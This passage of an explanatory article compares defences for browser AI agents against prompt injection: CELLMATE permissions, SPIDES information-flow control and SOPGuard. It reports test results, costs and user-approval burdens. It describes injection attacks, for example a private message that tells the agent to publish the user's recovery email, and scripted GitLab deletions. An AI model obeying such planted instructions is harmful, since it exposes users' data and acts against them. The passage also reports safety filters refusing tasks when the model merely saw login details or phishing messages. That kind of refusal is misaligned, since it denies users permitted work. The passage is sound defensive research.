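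The group tested the selection step on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly the right permissions for 207 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 204 and GPT-5.1 for 201. Some mistakes would have blocked part of the job. For example, when asked to create a list on a shopping site and then rename it, one model selected permission to create the list but not to rename it. Other mistakes gave the agent more permissions than it needed. In the 32 shopping tasks that also required a value such as a spending limit, the models got everything right in 26 to 31 cases.

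To test enforcement, the group assumed that an attacker had already taken over the agent. They gave the agent permission only to read GitLab issues and write on them, and scripted 12 harmful actions on the site, including deleting a project. The software blocked all 12. Loading a series of GitLab pages took 7.25% to 15% longer, depending on the size of the site's map, but users would hardly notice this delay compared with the model's processing time.

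All 12 attacks needed an action that the permissions excluded, so the test shows that the software enforces its rules but not that the rules are sufficient. CELLMATE doesn't track whether a stranger's text influenced a permitted action, so an agent allowed to comment on an issue could still post a secret there. Likewise, permission to send an email wouldn't ensure that it went to the supplier.

The group also didn't measure how many tasks agents could complete under these limits. The selection results suggest that few would fail for lack of permission if the request names the website. CELLMATE refuses access if the manager asks for "a coffee maker" without naming a shop. The system also depends on each site having an accurate map, which somebody must update when the site changes.

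### SPIDES: limits on influence and on readers

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to browser agents. The user lists the sites whose owners they trust. As with masking, those owners label the parts of each page that strangers wrote. They also record which sites may receive confidential data such as a saved address. SPIDES treats everything on unlisted sites as untrusted and public.

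The software hides both the untrusted and the confidential parts from the main model, and a second model can process them. The main model can also read the hidden text, but the stricter label then applies to everything it does for the rest of the task.

SPIDES lets the agent click, submit a form or open a page on a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, only if nothing untrusted has influenced the action. It lets the agent act on an untrusted site, or fill in a form on any site without submitting it, if either nothing untrusted has influenced the agent or the destination is allowed to read all the data involved. It asks the user about any action that breaks these rules.

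The group tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites it had built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and ran the tests five times with each of five models. In most of the attacks, once a model had read the attacker's text, the attacker could dictate what it did next. The model's own caution didn't count in these attacks, so the attack success rates don't predict how often attacks would succeed in everyday use.

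No attack succeeded against SPIDES. The group also tested SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues had proposed. It labels data by origin and asks the user before the agent writes the data to another origin. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. Wang and colleagues had reported no violations in their own tests, which covered only data moving between sites. Many of the new attacks stayed on one site or caused the agent to take a harmful action.

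In one of them, a private message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile. The data never left the site, so SOPGuard didn't ask for approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs. SPIDES prevented this every time because a stranger's message had influenced the attempt to save the profile.

A strict origin rule can also interrupt harmless work. One task required the agent to carry a product's name from a discount site to a price-comparison site. SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs and SPIDES in four. Zverev and colleagues therefore argue, against Trail of Bits' recommendation, that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users.

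Their perfect score depends on correct labels. The group wrote both the websites and the labels, whereas real site owners would have to label pages that change constantly. SPIDES also records permitted readers by site, not by person. If the manager writes to the supplier through webmail, the permitted reader is the webmail site, whoever the message is for, so the rule about readers can't distinguish the supplier from a stranger, unlike the email tool in the earlier example.

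### How many tasks the limits cost

People who want an agent to run errands may reasonably object that all these limits make it less useful. The SPIDES tests measure this for each model. The following percentages combine the group's results for tasks that depended on hidden data and tasks that didn't:

| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 82% |
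| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 67% |

SPIDES lowered the scores of three of the models by 5 to 11 percentage points. It made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5 and raised Claude Opus 5.5's score. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some responses when the model saw login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding that material, so the gain doesn't mean that the limits made the model more capable.

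The objection is stronger against cruder limits. Zverev and colleagues also tested a version of masking from Nikolić and colleagues in which the second model can't return free text. Agents using it completed only about 43% to 68% of tasks, although masking had reduced performance only slightly in its designers' own tests. The new tasks more often required the hidden text itself. Google hasn't published comparable figures for Agent Origin Sets, so outsiders can't tell how many tasks they interrupt.

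Running SPIDES also costs more, because the second model has to read the hidden text. The group estimates $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. The increase would be modest for a purchasing department but significant for a company that runs thousands of tasks a day.

The larger drawback may be the demand on the user's attention. The completion rates for SPIDES assume that someone is available to approve requests. It made an average of 1.84 requests for each completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. When the group held protection equal across the defences, SPIDES generally completed the most tasks with few approvals. Even so, a manager who gave the agent 20 similar errands a day could expect about 37 requests. The tests also assumed a user who could always tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but earlier research that Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite found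 that people often fail to notice warnings or act on them.
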